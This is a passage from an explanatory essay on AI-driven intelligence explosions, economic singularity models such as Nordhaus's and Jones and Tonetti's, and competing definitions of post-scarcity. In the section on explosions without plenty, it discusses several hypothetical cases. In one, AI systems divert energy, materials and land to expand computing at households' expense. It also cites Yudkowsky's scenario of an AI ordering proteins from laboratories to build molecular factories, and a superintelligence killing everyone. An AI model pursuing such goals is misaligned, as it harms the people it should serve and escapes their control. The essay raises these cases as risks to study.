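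The division changes how to interpret some of Thorstad's evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. One of his examples is computer chips, where the research effort needed to keep up Moore's Law rose about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. That is a little over four doublings of effort. Over the same period, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Chip research did get harder, but if research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, that number would have grown faster and faster.

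For software, the figures are much closer to 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, adopts an estimate of about 1.25 by Erdil and colleagues, who studied fields such as computer vision and computer chess. With *a* = 1, this gives the *b* = 0.8 column of the table. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, summarises a paper by Eth and Davidson in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The summary finds that software progress in several areas of computing probably outpaced growth in the number of human researchers. A companion essay, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), reports estimates from 0.8 to 3.5 by the research institute Epoch, and a figure of 1.2 by Davidson and Houlden, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Returns of 0.8 correspond to the *b* = 1.25 column, so the published ranges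 include both a runaway and a slowdown.

The ratio also doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be. *GATE* sets *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.32, which gives the same ratio of 1.25. In the feedback model above, these values would make each doubling take 0.95 times as long as the last, and the blow-up would come after about 18 years instead of under eight.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Tadepalli argues that a single number can't describe research input, because if it could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Improving efficiency alone would not cause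 an explosion, because the tasks still left to humans would limit the pace of research. Nor would improving only capability, since a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of task that AI can complete half the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The length AI can manage has doubled every four to seven months. The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases. It never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, and it happened 85 per cent of the time in the fifth with the fastest.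 Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49 per cent figure mostly reflects poor data on that input.

The past ratios also come from research done mostly by people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that AI's contribution to AI research, the newer part of the loop, is rising but still below the level that would sustain an acceleration.

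### Computing power and slow experiments

The simple feedback model counts only thinking as an input to research, but AI researchers also run experiments, which require chips. Suppose research output depends on thinking to the power 0.6 and on experiments to the power 0.4, and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling the quality of the software then doubles the thinking but not the experiments. The effective value of *a* falls from 1 to 0.6, and with *b* still at 0.8, progress slows down instead of exploding.

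Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computing power, as they have in the past. If software that is twice as good lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, *a* goes back to 1. This works only if small experiments can stand in for large ones. When researchers need to test an idea at the scale of the latest models, they may use a more efficient method to train a bigger model, so the number of such tests stays about the same.

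*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, tries to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, or how easily one can replace the other. In the main model, the two replace each other easily. In an alternative model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, so more thinking without more chips would achieve little. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and on computing power used for research, and their results don't show which model is right. Tadepalli's simulations leave out the possible bottleneck in computing power, so 49 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the overall chance of a software-only explosion.

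Delays can slow growth even when the feedback is strong. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, in which each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last. The reaction took two minutes to double because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the same growth per generation would have doubled the neutrons every tenth of a second. Training a new AI model causes a similar delay, which Forethought puts at about three months. In the *b* = 0.8 column, the tenth doubling takes barely longer than this training delay. To stay on the curve much beyond that doubling, developers would also have to shorten training runs, or rely on improvements that need no new run, such as better ways of using a finished model. Eth and Davidson think both training runs and experiments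 could speed up as algorithms improve.

### Software, chips and factories

AI could improve more than software. The Forethought essay distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of the AI supply chain each must involve.

| Kind | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a model (months) | about 50% | about 10^12 times |
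| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Refitting factories and making new chips (many months) | about 75% | about 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | All of that, plus building and running chip factories | Building factories (years) | about 90% | about 10^23 times, using energy captured on Earth |

Effective computing power counts better software as if it were more chips. The percentages are very rough, and they assume that AI has taken over the relevant work and that regulation and conflict don't interfere. The percentages rise down the table because each successive kind of explosion adds another feedback loop. The case for a full-stack explosion is the simplest. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, so if robots also improve their own design at all, growth accelerates, unless raw materials become too hard to extract. A full-stack explosion could therefore happen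 even if software alone were not enough.

Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect their own data on how it is done. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person. Chip production would come last, since it needs robots that can mine, transport and build, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

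The physical limits in the last column are too far off to slow the early stages. A factor of 10^12 is about 40 doublings, and the *b* = 0.8 curve would reach the fortieth about 11 days before it becomes infinite. Training runs and factory construction would slow the process long before then.

The three kinds would affect ordinary goods very differently. A software explosion needs no new physical equipment, but a full-stack explosion requires machines that can mine ore, construct buildings and run complicated production lines without human labour. Machines that could do this for chip factories could probably also make furniture or build flats, if someone directed them to.

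### From better minds to plentiful goods

Chalmers lists an end to poverty among the potential benefits of an intelligence explosion, and an end to the human race among the potential dangers. He doesn't claim that either would follow automatically. An explosion would make flats plentiful, for example, only if at least six further things were true.

1. **The systems produce useful designs.** The skill that feeds on itself is skill at AI research, and it has to carry over to architecture and engineering. Chalmers calls a failure at this point a "correlation obstacle". Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that AI might improve rapidly on narrow tasks in AI research without improving much at the broader work that the economy needs.
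2. **Someone, or some machine, builds the flats.** Workers or robots still have to clear the site, pour the foundations and connect the water.
3. **There is enough energy and material.** Buildings need steel, glass, cement and power. Thorstad doubts that mining, manufacturing and energy supply could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Forethought replies that when raw materials have become scarce in the past, innovation has more than made up for it, though that happened over decades.
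4. **Prices fall.** As with electronic books, sellers may keep the savings from cheaper production, and cheaper construction would not reduce the cost of land.
5. **The systems serve people.** They have to put their abilities into housing people, and not into something that merely resembles it or has nothing to do with it.
6. **People can get the flats.** Households would still need an income or an entitlement. In 1962, Good expected efficient robots to cause unemployment, and hoped that the machines would suggest political and economic remedies.

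If each of these six conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 per cent. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and one success could make another more likely. For example, a system that designs good flats may also design good construction robots.

### Two explosions without plenty

In the first case, the physical economy lags. Suppose AI software follows the *b* = 0.8 curve while a city's builders keep adding 2 per cent a year to its stock of flats. By the time the curve becomes infinite, the city has only about 17 per cent more flats. Its residents might have excellent medical advice and free legal help on their phones but still pay about the same rent as before.

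One reply is that such capable software would find faster ways to build. Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and uses the proteins they make to build molecular factories, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a conventional one. Some of the laboratories he had in mind could deliver within 72 hours. But the plan assumes that the AI could design working molecular factories with very little trial and error. No one has built such factories, and Kurzweil's promise of cheap goods depended on them too.

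Forethought's scenarios are less dramatic. In one, software and chip research are not enough for an explosion, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 because building things takes time. It eventually speeds up to doublings in months or less. In another, software quickly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and any explosion in chips and factories comes later. Goods could still become plentiful in both scenarios, but people might have superhuman software for years while the supply of goods stays ordinary.

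In the second case, the physical economy keeps up, but the systems pursue other goals. Suppose robots double in number every year, and the systems directing them aim to increase computing power. Output, measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, rises enormously. New power stations supply chip factories, new mines supply the power stations, and data centres cover land where people might have lived. Households compete with the machines for electricity, copper and space, so flats could become harder to get even as total production multiplies.

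Nothing in the feedback model rules this out, because *a* and *b* measure how fast systems improve, not what they try to do. Yudkowsky says that whether a very powerful AI would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals. Chalmers thinks that superintelligent systems which shared human values could presumably bring about a world that fits those values, so the outcome depends on whether people manage to instill them. Good's condition that the machine be docile addressed the same problem, but Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Forethought all end their quotations of him just before it. Docility would still not be enough to get flats built if the machines obeyed only a few owners who had no interest in building them.

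## What do economists mean by an economic singularity?

An economic singularity is a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth caused by computing and AI. The definition concerns how much an economy produces, not how clever its machines are or who receives the goods. In most models, the outcome depends on how easily computing can replace the other things production needs, such as workers, land and energy. Growth may accelerate without limit if computing replaces them easily, but otherwise even infinitely good computers would raise output only modestly.

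### How fast growth would have to be

*AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that US output per person has grown at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. The spread of electricity, cars and computers did not permanently raise that rate. Economists do not agree on how fast growth must be to count as a singularity, but the two most common thresholds are 20 and 30 per cent a year.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
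|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Many writers call growth "explosive" once it reaches about 30 per cent a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares growth forecasts, including one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects 30 per cent a year and perhaps "multiple doublings a year". Even two doublings a year would be growth of 300 per cent. At the low end, the paper draws on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu to estimate AI's total contribution at about 1.25 per cent of GDP over ten years, or 0.12 per cent a year.

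### Nordhaus's model

The Yale economist William Nordhaus first circulated the best-known model of an economic singularity in 2015 and published it in 2021. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), a revision from between those dates, describes an economy that makes everything from labour and computing capital. The number of workers stays constant. Firms invest a fixed share of output in more computing capital, and each unit of that capital becomes 10 per cent more effective every year.

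Nordhaus sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at 1.25. This means that when computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1.25 per cent more computing per worker. The extra quantity outweighs the lower price, so computing takes a growing share of income. With a constant workforce,

growth of output = *c* × (10% + growth of the stock of computing capital)

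where *c* is computing capital's share of national income. While *c* is small, rapid progress in computing hardly affects the total. As *c* approaches 1, output depends almost entirely on computing capital, and each unit of that capital produces about 10 per cent more than it did the year before. Firms invest the same share of this larger output, so the capital stock also grows faster each year. Growth therefore accelerates although innovation doesn't. In Nordhaus's simulation, the growth rate goes off the chart after about 70 years.

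Output in this model eventually grows roughly like a double exponential. The growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date, so Nordhaus's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

A smaller calculation shows how much depends on the elasticity. Suppose computing (*C*) and labour (*L*) have equal weights and start at 1 each, so that output (*Y*) is also 1. For an elasticity of *σ*, the standard formula is

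*Y* = (½*C*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

If computing increases 1,000-fold while labour stays the same, and the elasticity is 1.25, then *ρ* is 0.2 and 1,000^0.2 is about 3.98. The average of 3.98 and 1 is 2.49, and raising that to the fifth power gives an output of about 96. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, *ρ* is −1. The average of 1/1,000 and 1 is 0.5005, so output is 1/0.5005, or just under 2.

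| Computing multiplied by | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 32 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 42,400 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never more than double, however good computers become. At 1.25, it keeps rising.

Workers do well in the fast case, at least in theory. If they earn what an extra worker would add to output, their share of income falls from 50 to 20 per cent when computing improves 1,000-fold. But the economy becomes 96 times as large, so wages rise about 38-fold. Nordhaus's full simulation shows the same pattern, with wages growing by 200 per cent a year by year 80. This result depends on workers remaining useful in production. If machines could do every task more cheaply, the formula would give no reason to expect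 wages to stay high.

### Weak links and the price of a haircut

A removal firm can plan its routes with software, but people still have to carry the sofas. Perfect software would save some fuel and time, but after that the firm could move more furniture only by hiring more people. Economists call tasks like carrying the sofas weak links. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the tasks that improve slowly limit total output.

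In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described the effect on prices, now known as Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a worker can sew one shirt in an hour or give two haircuts, so a haircut costs half a shirt. A machine then lets the same worker sew ten shirts an hour. Barbers still give two haircuts an hour, but barbershops have to pay them about what they could earn making shirts, or they will leave. A haircut now costs five shirts. If people buy only a few more shirts when shirts get cheaper, haircuts take up a growing share of their spending, and economic growth slows towards the rate at which barbers become more productive.

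People might instead buy so many more shirts that the fast-improving industry comes to dominate spending. Nordhaus calls this "growth euphoria", but shows that it would not cause a singularity by itself, because total growth would only approach the growth rate of the shirt industry. He looked for the effect in 89 categories of US consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. Consistent with Baumol's argument, the share of spending on the categories whose prices fell fastest shrank slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

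Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea of weak links to the whole US economy. They treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do, with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

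With *s* at one half and *σ* at 0.5, the formula gives the same doubling as the table. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. Infinitely productive machines for all of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

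These results assume that the list of automated tasks stays fixed, but in practice it has grown. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth after 1950 if they had automated no further tasks, even if they had kept using ever better machines for the tasks already automated. Most of the gain came from automating more tasks, so an economic singularity depends on whether automation will extend to all of them.

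Growth depends heavily on whether machines can take over every task. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks, and people must always do the rest. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If machines take over the last 5 per cent as well, output no longer has this limit. Nordhaus makes a similar point with aircraft. Output per pilot doubles when a plane needs one pilot instead of two, but it has no upper limit when the plane needs none.

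Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030, but expects most of them to be things like energy rather than human labour. The post treats robots' lack of dexterity as a fairly ordinary engineering problem that better software is starting to solve. It accepts that care for dementia patients may resist automation, but argues that industrial expansion doesn't depend on it. That is a fair point about growth in machine production, but it doesn't address the needs of people who require care.

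Nordhaus is less worried about energy. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second, and the energy computers need per operation has since fallen by a factor of roughly ten trillion. However, computing is an unusually favourable example because a calculation can be made almost arbitrarily small. The amount of material in a tonne of steel can't be reduced, and chemistry sets a minimum for the energy needed to make steel from ore.

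### Nordhaus's tests, then and now

Nordhaus also asked which signs would appear in US statistics if a singularity were approaching. The 2017 version has six tests, which use data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, on no clear side of it | Ambiguous |
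| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s, then slowed to about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly, then nearly flat | Negative |
| Computing and other information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising overall, but computers' own share had fallen recently | Weakly positive |
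| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside the computer industry | No broad rise | Negative |

Nordhaus uses the last test to respond to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who complained that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus argued that if businesses were getting far better computing than the statistics recorded, the industries that used it should have become more productive, but they had not.

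Nordhaus extended the trends behind the two positive results in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's actual share would reach that level around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The two versions used different tests but reached nearly the same result. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that four of the first version's six predictions had the wrong sign, and that the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1. He noted that this was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, but thought it set a good standard for others. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the 2021 publication, lists six tests, including the price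 of capital goods and wage growth. Again only two point towards a singularity, both on a timescale of a century or more. The opening pages of the published article, reproduced in Climateer Invest's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), call its conclusion "tentative" and present the tests as a source of early warning.

All of this is now history. Even in the archive that Nordhaus (2021) deposited with the published article, the file on the capital stock dates from June 2014, years before the current generation of AI. Newer figures are available for three of the tests:

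- **Elasticity.** Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, well below 1. This would turn Nordhaus's ambiguous result into a negative one.
- **Capital's share.** In Jones and Tonetti's data, it rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. That is about 0.4 points a year, and a straight line at that pace would reach 80 per cent around 2120.
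- **Growth.** FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from an American think tank, finds no obvious rise in US growth above its trend. Since 2001, the only years above 3.5 per cent have been 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. This record concerns output growth, which is a rough stand-in for the productivity growth that Nordhaus tested.

The newer figures support Nordhaus's conclusion about the present, but they are weaker evidence about the future. Growth in his simulation takes about 70 years to exceed the chart's range, so an economy in its first decades on that path would look fairly ordinary. An elasticity estimated from past data also reflects which tasks machines could do at the time. Jones and Tonetti point out that the elasticity between capital and labour is no longer fixed once machines can take over new tasks, even if the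 tasks remain hard to substitute for one another.

One participant in the forum discussion also objected that Nordhaus's data were short-term and his assumptions about technology were opinionated. According to the same discussion, there is reason to distrust forecasts of an early singularity based on the long-run growth curve in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, because past acceleration may have come from population growth, which is unlikely to return.

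Nordhaus's tests also give early warning only if growth changes before anything else does. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's "mainline view" that growth stays at 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. If that view is right, the tests could fail to give any warning.

### Newer models of explosive growth

In several recent models, automation leads to more automation, an effect that Nordhaus's constant 10 per cent leaves out. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation raises output, part of that output pays for research, and the resulting ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. They run the model with two sets of assumptions.

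In the cautious run, machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task, as they have across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than they would have been without acceleration. In the fast run, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

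Jones and Tonetti combine the feedbacks into a single number, *Φ*. A simplified form of their model is the curve d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r* from the discussion of mathematical singularities, with *r* = *Φ*, so it reaches infinity in a finite time only if *Φ* is above 1. In the fast run *Φ* is 2.06, and the simple curve would reach infinity after about 23 years. Weak links lengthen this to about 40 years. In the cautious run *Φ* is 0.95, just below that threshold, and the economy instead slowly approaches a long-run growth rate of 19 per cent a year. That rate almost meets Nordhaus's definition of a singularity, but the economy takes a very long time to reach it.

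Neither run is a forecast. The fast run starts in 2020 with the US economy growing at 4.2 per cent, roughly double the historical rate. The cautious run depends on how quickly businesses automated tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti measured this by asking ChatGPT to judge lists of tasks year by year, a measurement they call "heroic". Halving the resulting rate of automation lowers their minimum estimate of machines' yearly advantage over people from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

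*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a true mathematical singularity in another way. Higher output generates more data, which helps firms automate more, which raises output further. Data brings diminishing returns, but it doesn't wear out as machines do. The key condition is that productivity rises as a power of output, *Y*^*ω*, where *ω* is greater than zero. If output is productivity times capital (*K*), then *Y* = *Y*^*ω* × *K*, which gives *Y* = *K*^(1/(1 − *ω*)) for *ω* below 1. If *ω* is 0.2, output rises as *K*^1.25, and a fixed rate of investment makes the capital stock follow the runaway curve with *r* = 1.25. Even a weak effect of output on productivity is therefore enough, provided that it never fades. The proof doesn't show whether real economies meet this condition indefinitely.

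Cunningham and colleagues add feedback through the wider economy to the software loop. Better AI could raise output, which would pay for more chips and data, which would improve AI further. Acceleration sustains itself if the combined strength of the software and economic loops exceeds 1, so it might happen even if the software loop is too weak on its own. But if AI adds nothing to output, the economic loops disappear. Weak links would make them small, because even infinitely productive software would add only about 2 per cent to GDP on Jones and Tonetti's figures. Applying the condition would require estimates of five further elasticities, including how strongly output responds to AI's capabilities.

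Research also has weak links. In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory with unlimited computing power would still have to wait for its people to do their work.

The models differ less than their headline numbers do, because the same equations can produce finite or infinite growth rates, depending on whether essential human tasks disappear and how strongly output feeds back into technology. The evidence so far doesn't settle either question, so growth above 30 per cent is possible in theory but not yet supported by national statistics.

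### Demand for computing

Cheaper computing would also need buyers. Quiggin asks whether they will spend enough to pay for the new data centres. That depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 per cent.

Suppose the price of computing halves. If the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same as before. If it is 0.5, they buy about 41 per cent more, and spending falls by 29 per cent. If it is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much, and spending rises by 41 per cent. After ten halvings, spending would be 3 per cent of its original level with an elasticity of 0.5, and 32 times its original level with an elasticity of 1.5. This is why Quiggin speaks of a "knife-edge". For decades, he writes, the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant.

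Quiggin thinks that if the elasticity stays near or below 1, people can still benefit greatly from cheap computing, but most of the money invested in data centres will be lost and the building boom will stop. An elasticity above 1 would keep the boom going but would not guarantee a singularity. If consumers spend a growing share of their income on computing, total growth only moves closer to that industry's own growth rate, as in Nordhaus's growth euphoria. Runaway growth in his model requires firms to use computing in place of workers and other inputs when they make ordinary goods.

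### Why fast growth would not end scarcity

GDP is the total value of goods, measured at their prices. To measure real growth, statisticians remove general price rises and then weight the growth in each good's quantity by that good's share of spending. A good that becomes very cheap therefore gets less weight, and a good that becomes free gets none.

An imaginary economy produces only translations and hours of nursing care, and total spending is £1,000 a year. Each year, machines multiply the number of translations by ten, while the nurses can provide only 100 hours of care. The last column shows real growth as US statisticians would calculate it, by averaging growth at the previous year's prices with growth at the current year's prices.

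| Year | Translations | Price of each | Hours of care | Price of an hour | Care's share of spending | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | £5 | 100 | £5 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5p | 100 | £9.50 | 95% | 140% |
| 3 | 10,000 | free | 100 | £10 | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 100,000 | free | 100 | £10 | 100% | 0% |

In year 2, the economy grows far faster than the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth, but patients get no more care than before, and each hour of care costs nearly twice as much. In year 4, the supply of translations grows tenfold, as it did in year 2, but economic growth is zero because the calculation no longer includes translations.

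Rapid GDP growth therefore doesn't show that the goods people lack have become plentiful, and some goods can become plentiful even when growth is slow. If AI made legal advice, tuition and entertainment free, GDP would miss much of the gain. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay, points out that AI might also speed up medical research while total growth stays modest. GDP counts spending on a cure but not the value of the extra years of life.

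The table also shows that care, which machines don't make cheaper, takes up all spending by year 3. Anyone who wants an extra hour of care must then take it from somebody else. Translation is no longer scarce, but care is as scarce as ever, and faster growth would provide more of it only if that growth included more nurses or machines that could do their work.

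## What would have to be true for scarcity to end?

In the imaginary economy of translations and nursing care, translations became free while care stayed as scarce as before. Whether that counts as an end to scarcity depends on the threshold, and writers on post-scarcity use at least four. Depending on the writer, scarcity ends when everyone's basic needs are met, when another unit of a good costs almost nothing to produce, when production takes little human work, or when nobody has to give up one thing to have another. A country could meet everyone's basic needs while bread still had a price and took a lot of human work to make, so people who use different thresholds can disagree about whether scarcity has ended there.

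### Enough for everyone's needs

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the economist John Maynard Keynes, divides needs into absolute needs, such as hunger, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only because they want to be above their neighbours. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would "prefer to devote [their] further energies to non-economic purposes".

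In 1930, Keynes expected the standard of life in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought the economic problem, meaning the struggle for subsistence, might then be solved or close to it, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. Neither condition held, since the Second World War began in 1939 and the world now has about four times as many people as it did in 1930.

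The growth he predicted was fairly ordinary. An eightfold rise in a century takes growth of 2.1 per cent a year, about the rate at which US output per person has grown for 150 years. His argument doesn't depend on thinking machines or accelerating growth, because absolute needs are fixed and steady growth eventually meets them, though no rate of growth can satisfy everyone's wish to be ahead of others. If a country produced a quarter of what its people needed for a decent life, growth of 2 per cent a year per person would close the gap in about 70 years.

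However, many people can still be in need when the average is high, and Keynes did not define success by the average. He expected larger and larger groups to escape economic necessity. The critical change would come when so many had escaped it that people's duty to their neighbours changed, because it would still make sense to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped making sense for oneself.

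Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist, thought the necessary technology already existed. *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (Bookchin, 1971) describes the prospect of "a sufficiency in the means of life" without daily toil, along with a wide range of luxuries. But Bookchin held that society was only on the threshold of post-scarcity, because it used its machines for profit and wasted much of what they made. He also thought it absurd to define post-scarcity as a large quantity of goods, which he compared to defining a living organism as a large quantity of chemicals. He considered the insecurity produced by class and hierarchy to be part of scarcity.

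Bookchin's definition of post-scarcity includes security. A tenant with a full fridge and a month's notice to leave has enough today but little security. This part of the definition is easy to test by asking whether people keep their food and homes when they lose their jobs. But Bookchin also required freedom and self-expression, and his ideal society had no private property and no state, so counting goods or secure households could never show that a society had met his full definition.

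*The World After Capital*, by the technology investor Albert Wenger, uses a simpler scale. A thing is scarce when there is less of it than people need, sufficient when there is enough for everyone's needs but providing it still takes substantial resources, and abundant when meeting those needs no longer takes substantial resources. Wenger calls land sufficient, because the planet has enough of it to house and feed everyone, and thinks digital information is becoming abundant. He separates needs from wants by example, counting water as a need and champagne as a want.

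Wenger counts food as scarce if people starve because not enough "has been produced (or made available)", a definition that covers both output and access. More wheat would relieve a famine after a failed harvest, but a family going hungry beside a full warehouse needs money or a right to some of the food.

### Goods that cost almost nothing to make

Economists commonly define anything with a price above zero as scarce. Wenger rejects this definition because ownership can make anything scarce in this sense. If a company owned the atmosphere and charged people to breathe, air would become scarce, although there would be as much of it as before.

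This is a good objection to using price as the threshold, but not to using marginal cost, because Global Air would still spend nothing to supply another breath.

Textbooks often argue that a good is scarce because people would want more of it than there is if its price were zero. Buechner (2014), in *A comment on scarcity*, replies that if someone forced every price to zero, nobody would produce anything and everyone would starve. That is true of prices set by decree, but if prices fell to zero because machines did all the work, production could continue as long as the machines' owners were willing to keep running them.

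A near-zero marginal cost can be misleading because it leaves out the cost of the first unit, as with the novelist's electronic book, and because it may hold only up to a limit. A solar panel already on a roof supplies another kilowatt-hour for almost nothing until it reaches full output. Any more then requires another panel, so a prediction of almost free energy has to include the amount.

### Little human work

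Karl Marx wrote the notes now known as *The Fragment on Machines* in 1858. He expected that as industry applied more science, workers would step aside from production and become its "watchman and regulator". Wealth would then depend less on hours of work than on the state of science and technology. Marx looked forward to a society that cut necessary labour to a minimum, left everyone time for art and science, and measured its wealth in disposable time. He quoted an 1821 pamphlet's claim that a nation is truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day instead of twelve.

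Marx thought machines would give everyone more free time only once workers controlled the surplus they produced. He argued that factory owners used machines to reduce the labour in each product, then had workers make as many products as possible, so people worked longer with the most advanced machinery than they had with the crudest tools. He expected some work to remain even after workers took control, and he rejected the French socialist Charles Fourier's idea that labour could become play.

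His complaint rests on the difference between how much work a product takes and how much work a person does in a week. If a shirt takes half as long to make, people can spend half as long making shirts or make twice as many in the same time. Keynes, who suggested a fifteen-hour week, expected both more goods and more leisure. For people who start with a 48-hour week to live eight times as well on 15 hours, they would have to produce about 26 times as much per hour. Over a century, that takes growth in output per hour of 3.3 per cent a year, compared with 2.1 per cent if they kept their old hours.

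Keynes also proposed the short week partly because he feared that most people would be miserable with nothing to do, and he wanted to share the remaining work as widely as possible. A society productive enough to need very little work could therefore still do a lot of it if its members wanted more goods or enjoyed their jobs.

### An end to choosing

The strictest threshold comes from the economist Lionel Robbins's 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, which defined economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". His simplest case is a man living alone who divides his time between producing things and resting. The man has to choose because he wants more of both than he has and can spend an hour on either but not both.

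If any of those conditions fails, people don't need to choose. Robbins wrote that the manna that fell from heaven in the Bible may have been scarce, but people had no decision to make about it if they could neither trade it nor save it for later. Air is free in his sense because breathing some of it still leaves everyone with as much as they want.

People who had as many goods as they liked would still have only 24 hours in a day. Someone who wants to paint for ten hours, see friends for ten and sleep for eight would need 28. A machine might let her manage on less sleep, but it might also offer her something else worth doing. A longer life would let her put off many choices, but not all of them, since two friends may still get married on the same afternoon. New pleasures can even increase what people give up when they spend an evening washing dishes, because the alternative is better.

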